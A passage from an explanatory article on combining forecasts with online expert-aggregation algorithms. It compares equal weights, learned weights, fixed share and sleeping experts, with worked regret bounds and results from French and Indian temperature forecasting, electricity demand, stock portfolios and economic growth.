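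The gradient trick removes this gap. The forecaster runs PhasedAggression on the linear losses $g_{i,t}$, computed at the combined forecast that PhasedAggression actually issues. Subtracting the smallest linear loss in each round and dividing by $E$, the largest possible gap between two of them, puts the numbers between 0 and 1. With uniform weights as $q$, the guarantee of 1 becomes $E$ on the original scale, and the convexity inequality gives

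$$L_T-L_T(u)\le\sum_{t=1}^T\sum_i\Big(w_{i,t}-\frac1N\Big)g_{i,t}\le E.$$

For squared loss on a range of 1, PhasedAggression's total loss therefore exceeds that of the uniform average of the forecasts by at most 2, for any $T$. The second guarantee carries over in the same way, because under linear losses the best expert does at least as well as any mixture.

This protection weakens the guarantee against the oracle combination. For ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret bound rises from 215 to about 3,300, or 0.33 per round, which is worse than the guarantee from always forecasting 0.5. After a million rounds, the bound is 0.05 per round. The method also guarantees constant regret against only one weight vector. To have constant regret against two different experts, a forecaster would have to compete with the better of them, which again leads to regret of order $\sqrt T$.

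The lower bounds apply to linear losses, so the trade-off can be less severe for curved losses. For example, with five experts and squared loss on a range of 1, exponential weights over the whole simplex have regret of at most 65 after 10,000 rounds against every constant combination, including the uniform average.

### When is each method the better choice?

How large a gain learned weights need to beat equal weights depends on the number of experts, $N$, and the number of rounds, $T$. The table gives Elliott and Liao's threshold, $(N-1)/T$, which is the percentage by which the squared error under equal weights must exceed the optimum before least-squares weights do better.

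| | $T=40$ | $T=400$ | $T=4{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 experts | 5% | 0.5% | 0.05% |
| 10 experts | 22.5% | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| 100 experts | too few rounds | 25% | 2.5% |

In the Irish electricity data, with six experts and 117 observations, the uniform average's squared error was 17% above the oracle combination's. That gap exceeds the 4% threshold, so learned weighting should outperform uniform averaging, even allowing for the oracle's in-sample advantage.

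Recent studies with large datasets do favour learned weights. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) compared 33 ways of combining 11 models on 50 datasets with about 90,000 time series. The best linear method had 5% less error than the median of the models' forecasts when forecasts were probabilistic, and 2.5% less when they were single numbers. The comparison slightly overstates the advantage of learning, because the linear method was the best of 18 on the test data, while the median was the better of only two simple averages. Bosch and colleagues also left out series too short for training. More flexible, non-linear combinations did slightly worse than the median.

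Differences in skill matter as much as the length of the record. In *Which Model, For Which Variable?*, Fracarolli and Riezler (2026) forecast up to 94 measurements and treatments of intensive-care patients in five hospital databases, with separate weights for each variable. When they added a strong tree-based model to a pool of weaker ones, equal weighting ranged from 0.8% better to 2.3% worse than the strong model alone. Learned convex weights did 3–6% better, although the gain was not statistically significant on one database.

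In their original pool, convex weights reduced the error by 8.7% on average compared with the best single model, while unrestricted regression weights reduced it by 4.9% and did worse than the single model on one database. The convex weights were also pulled towards a simple ranking of the models where data were scarce. Requiring convex weights limits estimation error by excluding the large positive and negative weights that regression can assign to near-identical experts.

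A clear difference in skill can make up for a fairly short record. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) fitted weights on two sources, one clearly better than the other, using only 19 past forecasts and outcomes, and the combination still beat both. *From Many Models, One* reports that online weighting beat simple averaging for quarterly US growth. The gap in skill also matters in theory, because the earlier constant bound on expected regret required one expert to be better than all the others by a fixed margin. *From Many Models, One* proves similar bounds for losses that depend on one another over time.

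These bounds require the best expert's lead to persist. It often did not in Stock and Watson's data, where a predictor that worked in one period or country could fail in another. A long record is then less informative, because least squares estimates an average of the weights that were best at different times. Equal weights are a sensible default when past accuracy predicts future accuracy poorly. A forecaster with hundreds of rounds, a few experts and a stable ranking has good reason to learn the weights instead.

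## How close do working forecasting systems come to the benchmark?

Daily temperature forecasting largely meets the conditions that favour learned weights. At the French weather service, two online algorithms had RMSEs within about 0.01 °C of the oracle combination's. The best evidence that an algorithm can beat the oracle comes from older electricity data.

### Temperature forecasts in France

Pfitzner and colleagues tested four algorithms at 33 weather stations from 30 March 2020 to 3 September 2023, about 1,250 days. All forecasts come from the midnight run of the weather models, at 18 lead times between 6 and 84 hours. That makes 594 pairs of station and lead time, each with its own weights.

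The pool has 11 experts. Six are the raw and statistically corrected forecasts of three weather models: IFS and ARPEGE, which are global, and AROME, which covers a smaller area on a much finer grid. The other five are the 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% quantiles of a corrected ensemble. AROME is available only up to 48 hours ahead, so the three longest lead times have nine experts. The corrections already remove much of the models' error (for IFS, they lower the RMSE from 1.95 to 1.42 °C), so the algorithms have less error to remove.

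Over all stations and lead times, the uniform average has an RMSE of 1.41 °C, the best expert 1.37 °C and the oracle combination 1.23 °C. The best expert and the oracle weights can differ for each pair of station and lead time. The table shows the algorithms' scores under squared loss and the percentage of the difference in squared error between the uniform average and the oracle combination that they eliminated. The percentages are approximate because they are calculated from rounded scores.

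| | RMSE without the gradient trick | RMSE with it | Share of the difference made up without it | Share with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BOA | 1.26 | 1.24 | 84% | 95% |
| EWA with the variance-based rate | 1.27 | 1.25 | 79% | 90% |
| ML-Prod | 1.31 | 1.25 | 57% | 90% |
| ML-Poly | 1.38 | 1.24 | 18% | 95% |

The gradient trick improved every algorithm, and ML-Poly by far the most. Without the trick, ML-Poly scored almost exactly the same as the best expert, which is the comparison point in its guarantee. With it, ML-Poly tied with BOA for the lowest RMSE. BOA, EWA and ML-Prod beat the best expert even without the trick, presumably because they kept weight on several good experts whose errors partly cancelled.

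The study also compares the algorithms with the National Blend of Models, which the US National Weather Service uses. This method subtracts each expert's recent average error from its forecast, then weights the experts by the inverse of their recent loss. The error correction means the combined forecast can fall outside the range of the experts' original forecasts, but its RMSE was still 1.31 °C, clearly higher than that of any of the four algorithms with the gradient trick.

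The aggregation takes roughly one minute on the weather service's supercomputer for about 2,500 stations and 32 lead times. The operational version uses only the last 60 days of data, whereas the scores above come from algorithms that used the whole past record.

### Are the differences statistically significant?

Pfitzner and colleagues ran Diebold–Mariano tests on each of the 594 pairs. These tests compare the average difference between two forecasters' losses with how much that difference varies over time. They also corrected for the number of tests, since some would otherwise look significant by chance. All the algorithms tested use the gradient trick.

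| Comparison | Pairs where the first is significantly better | Pairs where the second is significantly better |
|---|---|---|
| BOA and the uniform average | 99.7% | 0% |
| BOA and the best expert | 100% | 0% |
| BOA and the National Blend of Models | 93.3% | 0% |
| Oracle combination and BOA | 78.1% | 0% |
| Oracle combination and ML-Poly | 68.0% | 0% |
| Uniform average and best expert | 47.5% | 13.5% |

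In the last row, the uniform average has a higher overall RMSE than the best expert but wins significantly more often, so it must do much worse at a minority of stations or lead times. These most likely include the three stations in the Alps, where raw models often have the wrong altitude and the uniform average still gives them full weight. At a typical lowland station, a forecaster would have done quite well with equal weights, though still worse than with BOA.

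BOA did not fully match the benchmark, since the oracle combination was significantly better in 78.1% of pairs. However, the difference in RMSE was only about 0.01 °C, while the thermometers at nearly all stations have an uncertainty of 0.5 °C. Such a small difference can still be statistically significant because the two forecasts are almost the same every day, so the difference between their losses varies little.

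Part of the oracle's lead also comes from hindsight. With ten free weights and 1,250 outcomes, hindsight accounts for about $10\cdot1.51/1{,}250=0.012$ °C², or half of the difference between BOA and the oracle. This estimate assumes unbiased experts with stable errors. It is probably too high, because an oracle that gives some experts zero weight has fewer free weights to fit.

For large errors, BOA and the oracle do not differ significantly in any pair. The absolute error stays below 2.53 °C in 95% of BOA's forecasts, below 2.5 °C in 95% of the oracle's, and below 2.9 °C in 95% of the uniform average's.

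Pfitzner, Wintenberger and Mestre (2025), in *Contribution of Expert Aggregation to Temperature Prediction Part II*, lowered BOA's RMSE further with the same experts and test data by using the low and high quantiles only when a trained model predicted they would help.

### How does the observed gap compare with the worst-case bound?

The rounded scores imply that BOA's squared error exceeded the oracle's by about $1.24^2-1.23^2=0.025$ °C² per forecast. Because of the rounding, the actual difference could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.05 °C².

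For the gradient trick with the best fixed learning rate, the guaranteed regret per round is $M\sqrt{2\ln N/T}$. The value of $M$ has to be assumed. Subtracting the same number from all experts' forecasts in a round does not change the weights, so we can measure them from the combined forecast. If that forecast misses by 5 °C and an expert is another 5 °C away from it, the expert's linear loss is $2\cdot5\cdot5=50$ °C² in size. Taking 50 as the limit, with 11 experts and 1,250 days, gives

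$$50\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 11}{1{,}250}}\approx3.1\ \text{°C}^2.$$

This bound is twice BOA's mean squared error of 1.54 and more than 100 times the observed gap. An algorithm that only just met the guarantee could have an RMSE of 2.15 °C, which is worse than the raw IFS forecasts. The bound would fall to 0.025 only if the record lasted about 19 million days, or 52,000 years.

The assumption about $M$ also makes the bound smaller than it would be in a strict worst case. Temperatures could then range from −40 to 50 °C, and even the tighter calculation would give a bound of about 500 °C² per forecast.

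The second-order bounds are closer to the observed gap because they depend on the actual losses. Suppose the experts in the oracle combination are typically 1 °C away from the combined forecast, regardless of how large the combined forecast's error is. The sum of squares $V_i$ is then about $4\cdot1.54\cdot1{,}250=7{,}700$. The bound for ML-Prod with the best learning rates, $2\sqrt{V_i\ln N}$, is 272 in total, or 0.22 per forecast. That is about one fourteenth of the worst-case figure but still nine times BOA's observed gap.

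A worst-case bound therefore limits how badly an algorithm can do, but it is little help in predicting regret on ordinary data or in choosing between algorithms. Without the gradient trick, EWA did better than ML-Prod and ML-Poly, although both have second-order bounds that should suit atmospheric data better. Pfitzner and colleagues found this surprising and concluded that a forecaster has to test the algorithms on real data. The theory was more useful for choosing the target, because all the algorithms came close to the best mixture once they competed with mixtures instead of single experts.

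### Probability forecasts over India

The experiments with AdaWeather use whole distributions and a much less evenly matched pool of experts. Dhanuka and colleagues combined three machine-learned ensembles (FCN3, FGN and GenCast) with the European IFS-ENS and GEM. They forecast temperature 12 to 72 hours ahead on a grid of 15,609 points over India, and scored the forecasts for 2024 and 2025 by the CRPS. They took the outcomes from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather from observations and a weather model.

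They also trained a U-Net neural network on forecasts from 2019 to 2022. It assigns different weights to the ensembles at each grid point but does not change after training. Its combined forecast can serve as a sixth expert for the online algorithms.

| Method | Average CRPS (°C) |
|---|---|
| VT-MOS with the U-Net as an extra expert | 0.503 |
| VT-MOS, which competes with the oracle combination | 0.515 |
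| Exponential weights, which compete with the best expert | 0.537 |
| U-Net alone | 0.541 |
| Best single ensemble, FCN3 | 0.583 |
| Equal weights | 0.699 |

In India, equal weights did 20% worse than the best single ensemble, whereas in France the two performed about equally well. The experts' skill varies far more in India. GEM scored 0.615, close to FCN3, while FGN, GenCast and IFS-ENS all scored above 1. Equal weighting gave these three ensembles 60% of the total weight.

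FCN3 was clearly the best ensemble at 12 hours, with a CRPS of 0.474 against GEM's 0.623, but GEM was slightly better at 72 hours. The best ensemble also varied by region, so using FCN3 for every forecast would not have been ideal.

In the Indian comparison, changing the target from the best expert to the best mixture lowered the CRPS by 4%. In France, adding the gradient trick to BOA lowered the squared error by a similar 3%. The Indian comparison isolates the effect of the target less well, because VT-MOS also has a different learning rate and combines the distributions with a non-linear formula.

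Adding the U-Net brought a further 2% improvement. Its weights vary from place to place, so it gives the pool a forecast that no constant weighting of the five ensembles can reproduce. But when Dhanuka and colleagues added a different trained network, MoWE, the overall score stayed at 0.515.

The best-expert algorithm did worse than equal weights in all ten cities, which raises doubts about it. In Delhi, its CRPS was 1.055, compared with 0.885 for equal weights and 0.644 for FCN3 alone. Over two years, exponential weights should have come close to the best ensemble's score. The city scores are also hard to reconcile with the algorithm's good India-wide score, and the paper does not explain the difference. VT-MOS beat FCN3 in every city.

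Dhanuka and colleagues compared VT-MOS with the oracle combination only on a patch of 10 by 8 points in northern India, because they considered the oracle too computationally demanding for the full grid. We therefore don't know how close VT-MOS came to the oracle over India as a whole. On the patch, the regret grew slowly and looked roughly logarithmic, as their theorem predicts. However, they chose the patch where VT-MOS with the U-Net improved most on the U-Net alone, so the results may be better there than elsewhere.

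### Can an online algorithm beat the oracle combination?

An online combiner can sometimes outperform this benchmark, as in the earlier example of two experts who swap roles halfway through the record. The claim by Dhanuka and colleagues that "No online combiner can outperform this oracle in expectation" is therefore not true in general.

The remark does hold in the special case where the rounds are independent draws from one distribution and an algorithm chooses convex weights using only earlier rounds. The same constant weights then minimize expected loss in every round, so no such algorithm can have a lower expected total loss than they do. The oracle, which fits its weights to the actual outcomes, does at least as well as those constant weights. Weather and electricity demand are not independent draws from one distribution.

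Electricity data from the 2000s provide a real counterexample. *Forecasting electricity consumption by aggregating specialized experts* (2012) covers two datasets:

- The Slovak data have 35 experts and 1,095 days, from 2005 to 2007, with one forecast a day for the hour from 11:00 to 12:00.
- The French data have 24 experts and 320 days, from September 2007 to August 2008, with a forecast for every half-hour. The algorithms have to issue all 48 forecasts for the next 24 hours at noon.

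The table gives the RMSEs. The algorithms chose their learning rates as they went along, using whichever rate had worked best so far.

| | Slovakia (MW) | France (GW) |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 31.1 | 0.724 |
| Best expert | 30.4 | 0.782 |
| Oracle combination | 29.2 | 0.683 |
| EWA | 30.7 | 0.724 |
| EWA with the gradient trick | 28.4 | 0.640 |

With the gradient trick, EWA's RMSE was still 3% below the oracle's in Slovakia, and it was 6% below it in France, so the advantage does not depend on choosing the learning rate in hindsight. Without the trick, EWA did no better than the uniform average in France and only slightly better in Slovakia.

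The comparison with the oracle is approximate because some experts issue no forecast in some rounds. The study therefore rescales the oracle's weights over the active experts and counts each round in proportion to those experts' combined weight before rescaling. In Slovakia, good experts tended to issue no forecast in difficult rounds, which makes the oracle's RMSE misleadingly low, so the algorithm's true lead may be larger. In France, experts were more active in difficult rounds, so the lead there may be overstated.

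On the Slovak data, the learning rate that minimises the worst-case bound for the gradient trick is about $2\times10^{-8}$, but the rate that worked best was $10^{-4}$, about 5,000 times higher. At $10^{-7}$, which is already above the theoretical value, the weights hardly moved in three years and the RMSE was 31.3, about the same as for the uniform average.

### Stock portfolios and economic growth

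In finance, Remlinger and colleagues compared BOA with the oracle combination of their thirteen portfolios, using US stocks from 1987 to 2016. Each portfolio buys the 10% of stocks with the highest forecast returns and bets against the 10% with the lowest. The Sharpe ratio in the table is the average annual return divided by its volatility.

| Portfolio | Annual return | Sharpe ratio | Loss in the worst month |
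|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform average | 36% | 2.56 | 18% |
| Best expert, a neural network | 50% | 2.74 | 16% |
| Best constant weights for 1986 | 36% | 2.28 | 13% |
| Best constant weights for the previous year | 43% | 2.60 | 16% |
| BOA | 49% | 2.77 | 8% |
| Oracle combination | 50% | 2.92 | 7% |

BOA's Sharpe ratio was a little over halfway from the uniform average's to the oracle combination's. It was only very slightly higher than the best expert's, but BOA's worst monthly loss was half as large as the best expert's.

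The weights fitted to 1986 did worst. They scored the same as a single linear regression model on every measure in the study, so the best mixture for that year evidently put all its weight on that model. Twelve monthly outcomes were far too few to choose weights for the next thirty years. Refitting the weights every year helped, but BOA, which keeps updating its weights using the whole record to date, did better.

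These scores do not measure regret directly. BOA's target, the return of the stocks that turned out best, favours experts with high returns, while the Sharpe ratio is also higher when volatility is lower. For the 1,000 smallest companies, BOA returned 97% a year compared with 73% for the uniform average, but its volatility was 37% compared with 24%. Its Sharpe ratio was therefore lower, at 2.59 compared with 3.07.

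For economic growth, *From Many Models, One* reports the uniform average but not the oracle combination. The experts are 1,000 small neural networks with randomly drawn internal connections, and the task is to forecast US growth one quarter ahead over 48 quarters. In the most varied pool built from the strongest type of network, the uniform average cut squared error by 17% relative to always forecasting the historical mean. Relative to the same baseline, follow the leader cut it by 54%, and AdaHedge, a form of exponential weights that sets its own learning rate, cut it by 52%.

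This is consistent with the finding that learned weights need long records, because the 1,000 networks differ widely in skill and neither algorithm estimates the best mixture of them. Finding a good single expert is easier. When the networks differed only in their random connections, the algorithms' advantage over the uniform average was smaller. The uniform average had a squared error 27% below that of the historical mean, and both algorithms had one 41% below it.

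The study repeats the comparison for sixteen pools of networks. AdaHedge beat the uniform average in all of them. Follow the leader often had the lowest error of all, but in two pools its error was 8% and 22% higher than the uniform average's.

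## What if the best weights change over time?

During a cold spell of about ten days at Chamonix in December 2021, only two experts, the 10% and 30% quantiles, were accurate. But all four algorithms that Pfitzner and colleagues tested kept their weights near zero throughout.

The weights depend on cumulative losses, so an expert that has fallen far behind can take a long time to catch up, even once it becomes the best. Suppose the cold quantile's squared error is on average 3 °C² higher than a good expert's. After 620 days, the quantile is 1,860 °C² behind. If the good expert then misses by 5 °C every day while the quantile is exactly right, the quantile makes up 25 °C² a day and would need 75 days to catch up.

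The algorithms at Chamonix used the gradient trick, which changes how losses are measured but still adds them up over the whole record. BOA also penalizes forecasts that are far from the combined forecast, which makes recovery even harder.

An algorithm can fail in this way and still have low regret against the oracle combination, because the ten days make up only 0.8% of the record and the best constant weights hardly reflect them either. In the National Blend of Models, by contrast, bias correction makes the experts so alike that their weights are almost equal. The blend therefore always uses the quantiles, but they are no longer especially cold or warm.

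### Forgetting old data

A simple remedy is to compute the weights from a sliding window of only the last $w$ days. Pfitzner and colleagues tried windows of 60 days and longer. With a 500-day window, the weights changed much faster, and even the quantiles sometimes had large weights. But none of the algorithms gave the two cold quantiles much weight during the December spell, because ten good days had little effect in a window with 490 others.

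Shorter windows generally raised the average error. One exception was a window of about 360 days, which did better than slightly shorter ones, probably because it includes days from the same season a year earlier. Even with 60 days, every algorithm had a lower RMSE than the best expert's 1.37 °C. This may be because, by the earlier formula for estimation error, ten free weights and 60 outcomes should put the squared error only about 17% above the optimum, which would raise the oracle's RMSE from 1.23 °C to about 1.33 °C.

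Some of the faster shifts in weight were noise, because the corrected versions of IFS and AROME make very similar forecasts and weight can jump between them for little reason. Other shifts reflected real changes, since all the algorithms sometimes moved weight to the same expert at once.

### Benchmarks with moving weights

A window changes the algorithm but leaves open what it should achieve. A more demanding benchmark uses a different weight vector $q_t$ in each round. Regret against it, known as dynamic regret, is

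$$\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(w_t)-\sum_{t=1}^T \ell_t(q_t).$$

The benchmark needs some limit on how much its weights can change. One option is to limit the number of switches, meaning rounds in which $q_t$ differs from $q_{t-1}$. The benchmark might then be the best sequence of single experts with at most five switches. The other option is to limit the path length,

$$P=\sum_{t=2}^T\sum_{i=1}^N|q_{i,t}-q_{i,t-1}|.$$

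Constant weights have a path length of zero. Moving all the weight from one expert to another adds 2. Moving 0.001 of the weight between two experts in each of 200 rounds adds only 0.4 in total, although it counts as 200 switches.

### Fixed share

Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth introduced the best-known algorithm for such benchmarks, fixed share, in 1998. It adds one step to exponential weights. After each round, the algorithm does the following:

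1. It computes each expert's loss, or its linear loss $g_{i,t}$ if the algorithm uses the gradient trick.
2. It applies the usual exponential update, which gives provisional weights $v_{i,t+1}$.
3. It mixes in a small share $\alpha$ of the uniform weights,
$$w_{i,t+1}=(1-\alpha)\,v_{i,t+1}+\frac{\alpha}{N}.$$

No weight can fall below $\alpha/N$, so an expert can recover quickly after a long bad record.

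In the earlier example where the outcome is always 0, expert A forecasts 0 for 50 rounds and then 1 for 50 rounds, while expert B does the reverse. The table gives total squared losses, with $\eta=0.5$ for all three algorithms.

| Method | Total loss |
|---|---|
| EWA on the experts' own losses | 48.5 |
| Oracle combination | 25 |
| The same EWA with fixed share, $\alpha=0.01$ | 7.0 |
| Gradient trick without fixed share | 4.9 |
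| Switching from A to B at halfway | 0 |

After the swap, EWA takes 50 rounds to equalize the two weights, while fixed share takes eight. The gradient trick also recovers quickly here, because the linear losses shrink as the combined forecast approaches the outcome, so A never builds a long lead. But on noisy data, an expert outside the best mixture keeps falling further behind, so the gradient trick alone is not enough.

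Cesa-Bianchi, Lugosi and colleagues (2012), in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)*, prove a bound that covers both switching experts and moving mixtures. If the linear losses lie between 0 and 1, the dynamic regret of fixed share is at most

$$\frac1\eta\Big[\ln N+\frac P2\ln\frac N\alpha+\Big(T-1-\frac P2\Big)\ln\frac1{1-\alpha}\Big]+\frac{\eta T}{8}.$$

The first and last terms are the same as in EWA's bound. The second accounts for changes in the benchmark. Because the algorithm gives every expert a weight of at least $\alpha/N$, moving all the benchmark's weight to a new expert adds at most $\ln(N/\alpha)/\eta$ to the bound. The third term accounts for sharing weight among the experts while the benchmark stays the same.

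A benchmark that switches experts $m$ times has $P=2m$. *Adaptive Bayesian Online Learning via Expert Aggregation* gives the regret with the best $\eta$ and $\alpha$ as of order $\sqrt{Tm\ln(NT)}$. For mixable losses, the order is only $m\ln(NT)$. With ten experts, 10,000 rounds and five switches, the general bound is 533. For squared loss on a range of 1, the term $\eta T/8$ disappears and the bound falls to 114, compared with 4.6 against the best single expert. The bounds of 114 and 4.6 apply only to benchmarks that use a single expert in each round.

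For general convex losses, no algorithm can do much better than fixed share. *Optimal Tracking in Prediction with Expert Advice* (Gokcesu and Kozat, 2022) proves a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T(1+P/2)\ln N}$ for losses with a fixed range. In the same example, if the linear losses differ by at most 2, this lower bound is 300 and the upper bound for fixed share is 1,066.

### Does curvature still help?

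Against constant weights, the curvature of the loss reduces regret from order $\sqrt T$ to order $\ln T$. For a rough calculation when the benchmark's weights change, we can divide the record into $K$ equal pieces and replace the weights in each piece with constant ones. The total regret against these piecewise constant weights is about $K$, ignoring logarithms and factors of $N$.

The constant weights also have a higher loss than the moving ones. If this extra loss is proportional to the change in the weights, it adds up to about $TP/K$, and the best $K$ gives a total of order $\sqrt{TP}$. If it grows with the square of the change, as it does near the minimum of a smooth curved loss, a steady drift adds only about $TP^2/K^2$, and the best $K$ gives a total of order $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$. For $T=10{,}000$ and $P=1$, these rates are 100 and about 22.

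Weight changes with the same path length can have very different effects on the log loss. Suppose only one expert gives the actual outcome a positive probability. Raising that expert's weight from 0.001 to 0.002 lowers the log loss by 0.69, while raising it from 0.500 to 0.501 lowers the loss by 0.002.

In September 2026, Zhang and colleagues proved that this sensitivity near zero rules out the faster rate in general. For log loss, every algorithm has worst-case dynamic regret of at least order

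$$\max\big\{N\ln T,\ \min\{T,\sqrt{NTP}\}\big\}.$$

With $P=0$, this is the known rate for constant weights. For five experts, 10,000 rounds and $P=1$, the two main terms are 46 and 224, so even modest movement in the weights can account for most of the regret.

The hard case divides the record into $K$ blocks and uses $N$ experts, each certain of a different outcome. One outcome occurs almost all the time. In each block, every other outcome is either rare or impossible, and the algorithm has to learn again which ones can occur. This adds regret of order $N$ per block. But the best weights on the experts predicting rare outcomes are tiny, so the weights change by only about $NK/T$ between blocks. The path length is therefore about $NK^2/T$. Choosing $K$ near $\sqrt{TP/N}$ makes this about $P$ and the total regret of order $\sqrt{NTP}$.

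Zhang and colleagues also give an algorithm, Universal Dynamic Portfolio, whose regret has the optimal dependence on $T$ and $P$ up to logarithmic factors. It runs Cover's universal portfolio and, before round $t$, mixes a share $1/t$ of the uniform distribution over the simplex into its current distribution. This applies fixed share to all the mixtures instead of to the $N$ experts. The forecaster does not need to know $T$ or $P$.

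The same algorithm has lower regret when the benchmark's changes have a favourable structure:

- If all the benchmark's weights stay well above zero, regret grows like $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$. The bound gets worse as the smallest weight approaches zero.
- If the weights change in only $S$ rounds, regret is of order $N(S+1)\ln(NT)$, however large the changes are.
- If the weights move in every round but by less and less, the bound can be lower than either of these. In an example with two assets and steps that shrink like $1/t^2$, regret is of order $T^{1/5}$, up to logarithmic factors.

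Squared loss on a bounded range has bounded slopes, and another of their algorithms achieves the $T^{1/3}P^{2/3}$ rate for every benchmark sequence. The $\sqrt{TP}$ barrier therefore comes from the steepness of the log loss near zero and does not apply to all curved losses.

### Experts that forecast only in some rounds

Another approach is to use an expert only when it is likely to be good. Yoav Freund and colleagues developed this idea, called sleeping experts, in 1997. In each round, the algorithm combines only the forecasts of the experts that are awake, after rescaling their weights to sum to one. For example, if three experts have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and the third is asleep, the algorithm uses weights of 0.67 and 0.33 for the first two.

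When updating the weights, the algorithm treats a sleeping expert as if it had made the same forecast as the combination. The expert's excess loss is then zero, so the round counts neither for nor against it. For example, a cold quantile that sleeps on ordinary days is not penalized for them. The regret against an expert and the sum of squares $V_i$ in BOA's second-order bound include only the rounds in which that expert was awake.

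Electricity forecasters often know in advance when an expert should be awake, for example because it specialises in winter or public holidays, but a calendar can't show when weather models will all be too warm. In Part II of their study, Pfitzner and colleagues therefore train boosted decision trees to predict the error of BOA run without the four outer quantiles. If the trees predict that this forecast will be at least 0.5 °C too warm, the 10% and 30% quantiles wake. If they predict that it will be at least 0.5 °C too cold, the 70% and 90% quantiles wake. Otherwise all four sleep. The other seven experts are always awake.

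The trees use information already known when the forecast is issued, such as the disagreement among the experts and their errors at the first lead time. The method retrains the trees before every forecast, using past data for that station and lead time. It leaves the four quantiles out of the aggregation for the first 99 days because there is too little data to train on.

The table compares BOA with and without sleeping experts. The last two columns give the absolute error that 95% of forecasts stay below. All figures are in °C.

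| | RMSE, BOA | RMSE, sleeping experts | 95% limit, BOA | 95% limit, sleeping experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All stations and lead times | 1.24 | 1.21 | 2.53 | 2.46 |
| Chamonix, 48 hours ahead | 1.68 | 1.54 | 3.53 | 3.06 |
| Observed temperature between −1 and 1 °C, November and December | 1.45 | 1.29 | 2.53 | 2.15 |

During the Chamonix cold spell, the trees activated the right quantiles and the errors were clearly smaller. Accuracy near freezing matters because it affects whether a forecaster predicts rain or snow. However, that row selects days by observed temperature, so a method that favoured colder forecasts could also look good there.

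The new method's overall RMSE of 1.21 °C is lower than the oracle combination's 1.23 °C, which none of the algorithms in Part I beat. Its improvement on BOA is statistically significant for 36.4% of the pairs of station and lead time, and BOA is never significantly better. Compared with the oracle, the new method is significantly better in 31.3% of pairs and significantly worse in 23.1%. Its advantage comes partly from using that day's early temperature readings, which the oracle's constant weights cannot respond to.

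The method did not reduce large errors everywhere. For Montpellier, Orange, Perpignan and Tarbes, the 95% limit was higher than BOA's at more than half of the lead times. The trees' choices of which experts to wake had a skill score of only 0.23, where random guesses score 0 and perfect choices score 1. With perfect choices, the overall RMSE would have been 1.08 °C.

Pfitzner and colleagues also calculated that the RMSE would be 0.89 °C if the forecast had no error on days when the trees activate a quantile. They concluded that better specialised experts offer the larger potential gain. But no real expert could remove all error on those days, so the comparison favours better experts too strongly.

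BOA's regret bound holds whichever experts are awake, but it does not guarantee that the trees select the right ones. Part II's bound against a changing sequence of experts gets worse with every wrong selection.

### When is a moving benchmark worth its cost?

Letting the benchmark's weights change over time lowers its loss but raises the regret bound. The table uses the bound for fixed share with the gradient trick, for ten experts, 10,000 rounds and squared loss on a range of 1. The last column shows how much lower the changing benchmark's loss must be than the oracle combination's for the changing benchmark to give the better guarantee.

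| Full switches allowed | Path length | Regret bound | Reduction needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 215 | |
| 1 | 2 | 544 | 0.033 |
| 5 | 10 | 1,066 | 0.085 |
| 20 | 40 | 1,963 | 0.175 |

If the oracle combination loses 0.02 per round, as in an earlier example, even a moving benchmark with no loss could not reduce the loss enough to justify one switch, so the constant benchmark gives the better guarantee. In the example where A and B swap roles, the constant combination loses 0.25 per round and a single switch removes all of that loss, so the moving benchmark is clearly better on a long record.

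Protecting against changes also weakens the guarantee when none occur. If a forecaster sets $\eta$ and $\alpha$ for five switches but the best weights stay constant, the regret bound against the oracle combination is about 600 instead of 215.

The guarantee also depends on how long a change lasts. For linear losses between 0 and 1, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues show that fixed share, tuned for intervals of up to $\tau$ rounds, has regret of at most $\sqrt{\tau\ln(eN\tau)/2}$ against the best constant weights on every such interval. With 11 experts, this bound is 0.53 per round for a ten-day interval, 0.20 for 100 days and 0.07 for 1,000 days. The guarantee is very weak for an event as short as the Chamonix cold spell.

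The French experiments gave similar results. Pfitzner and colleagues found that fixed share could put more weight on the quantiles, but its forecasts were noisier than those of the algorithms in Part I. They argue that fixed share suits abrupt changes that last a long time, whereas a usually poor weather expert tends to be right for only one or a few days. By the time the losses show that such an expert has become useful, the event may be over. A forecaster then needs a signal available beforehand, such as disagreement among the experts, which the trees use.
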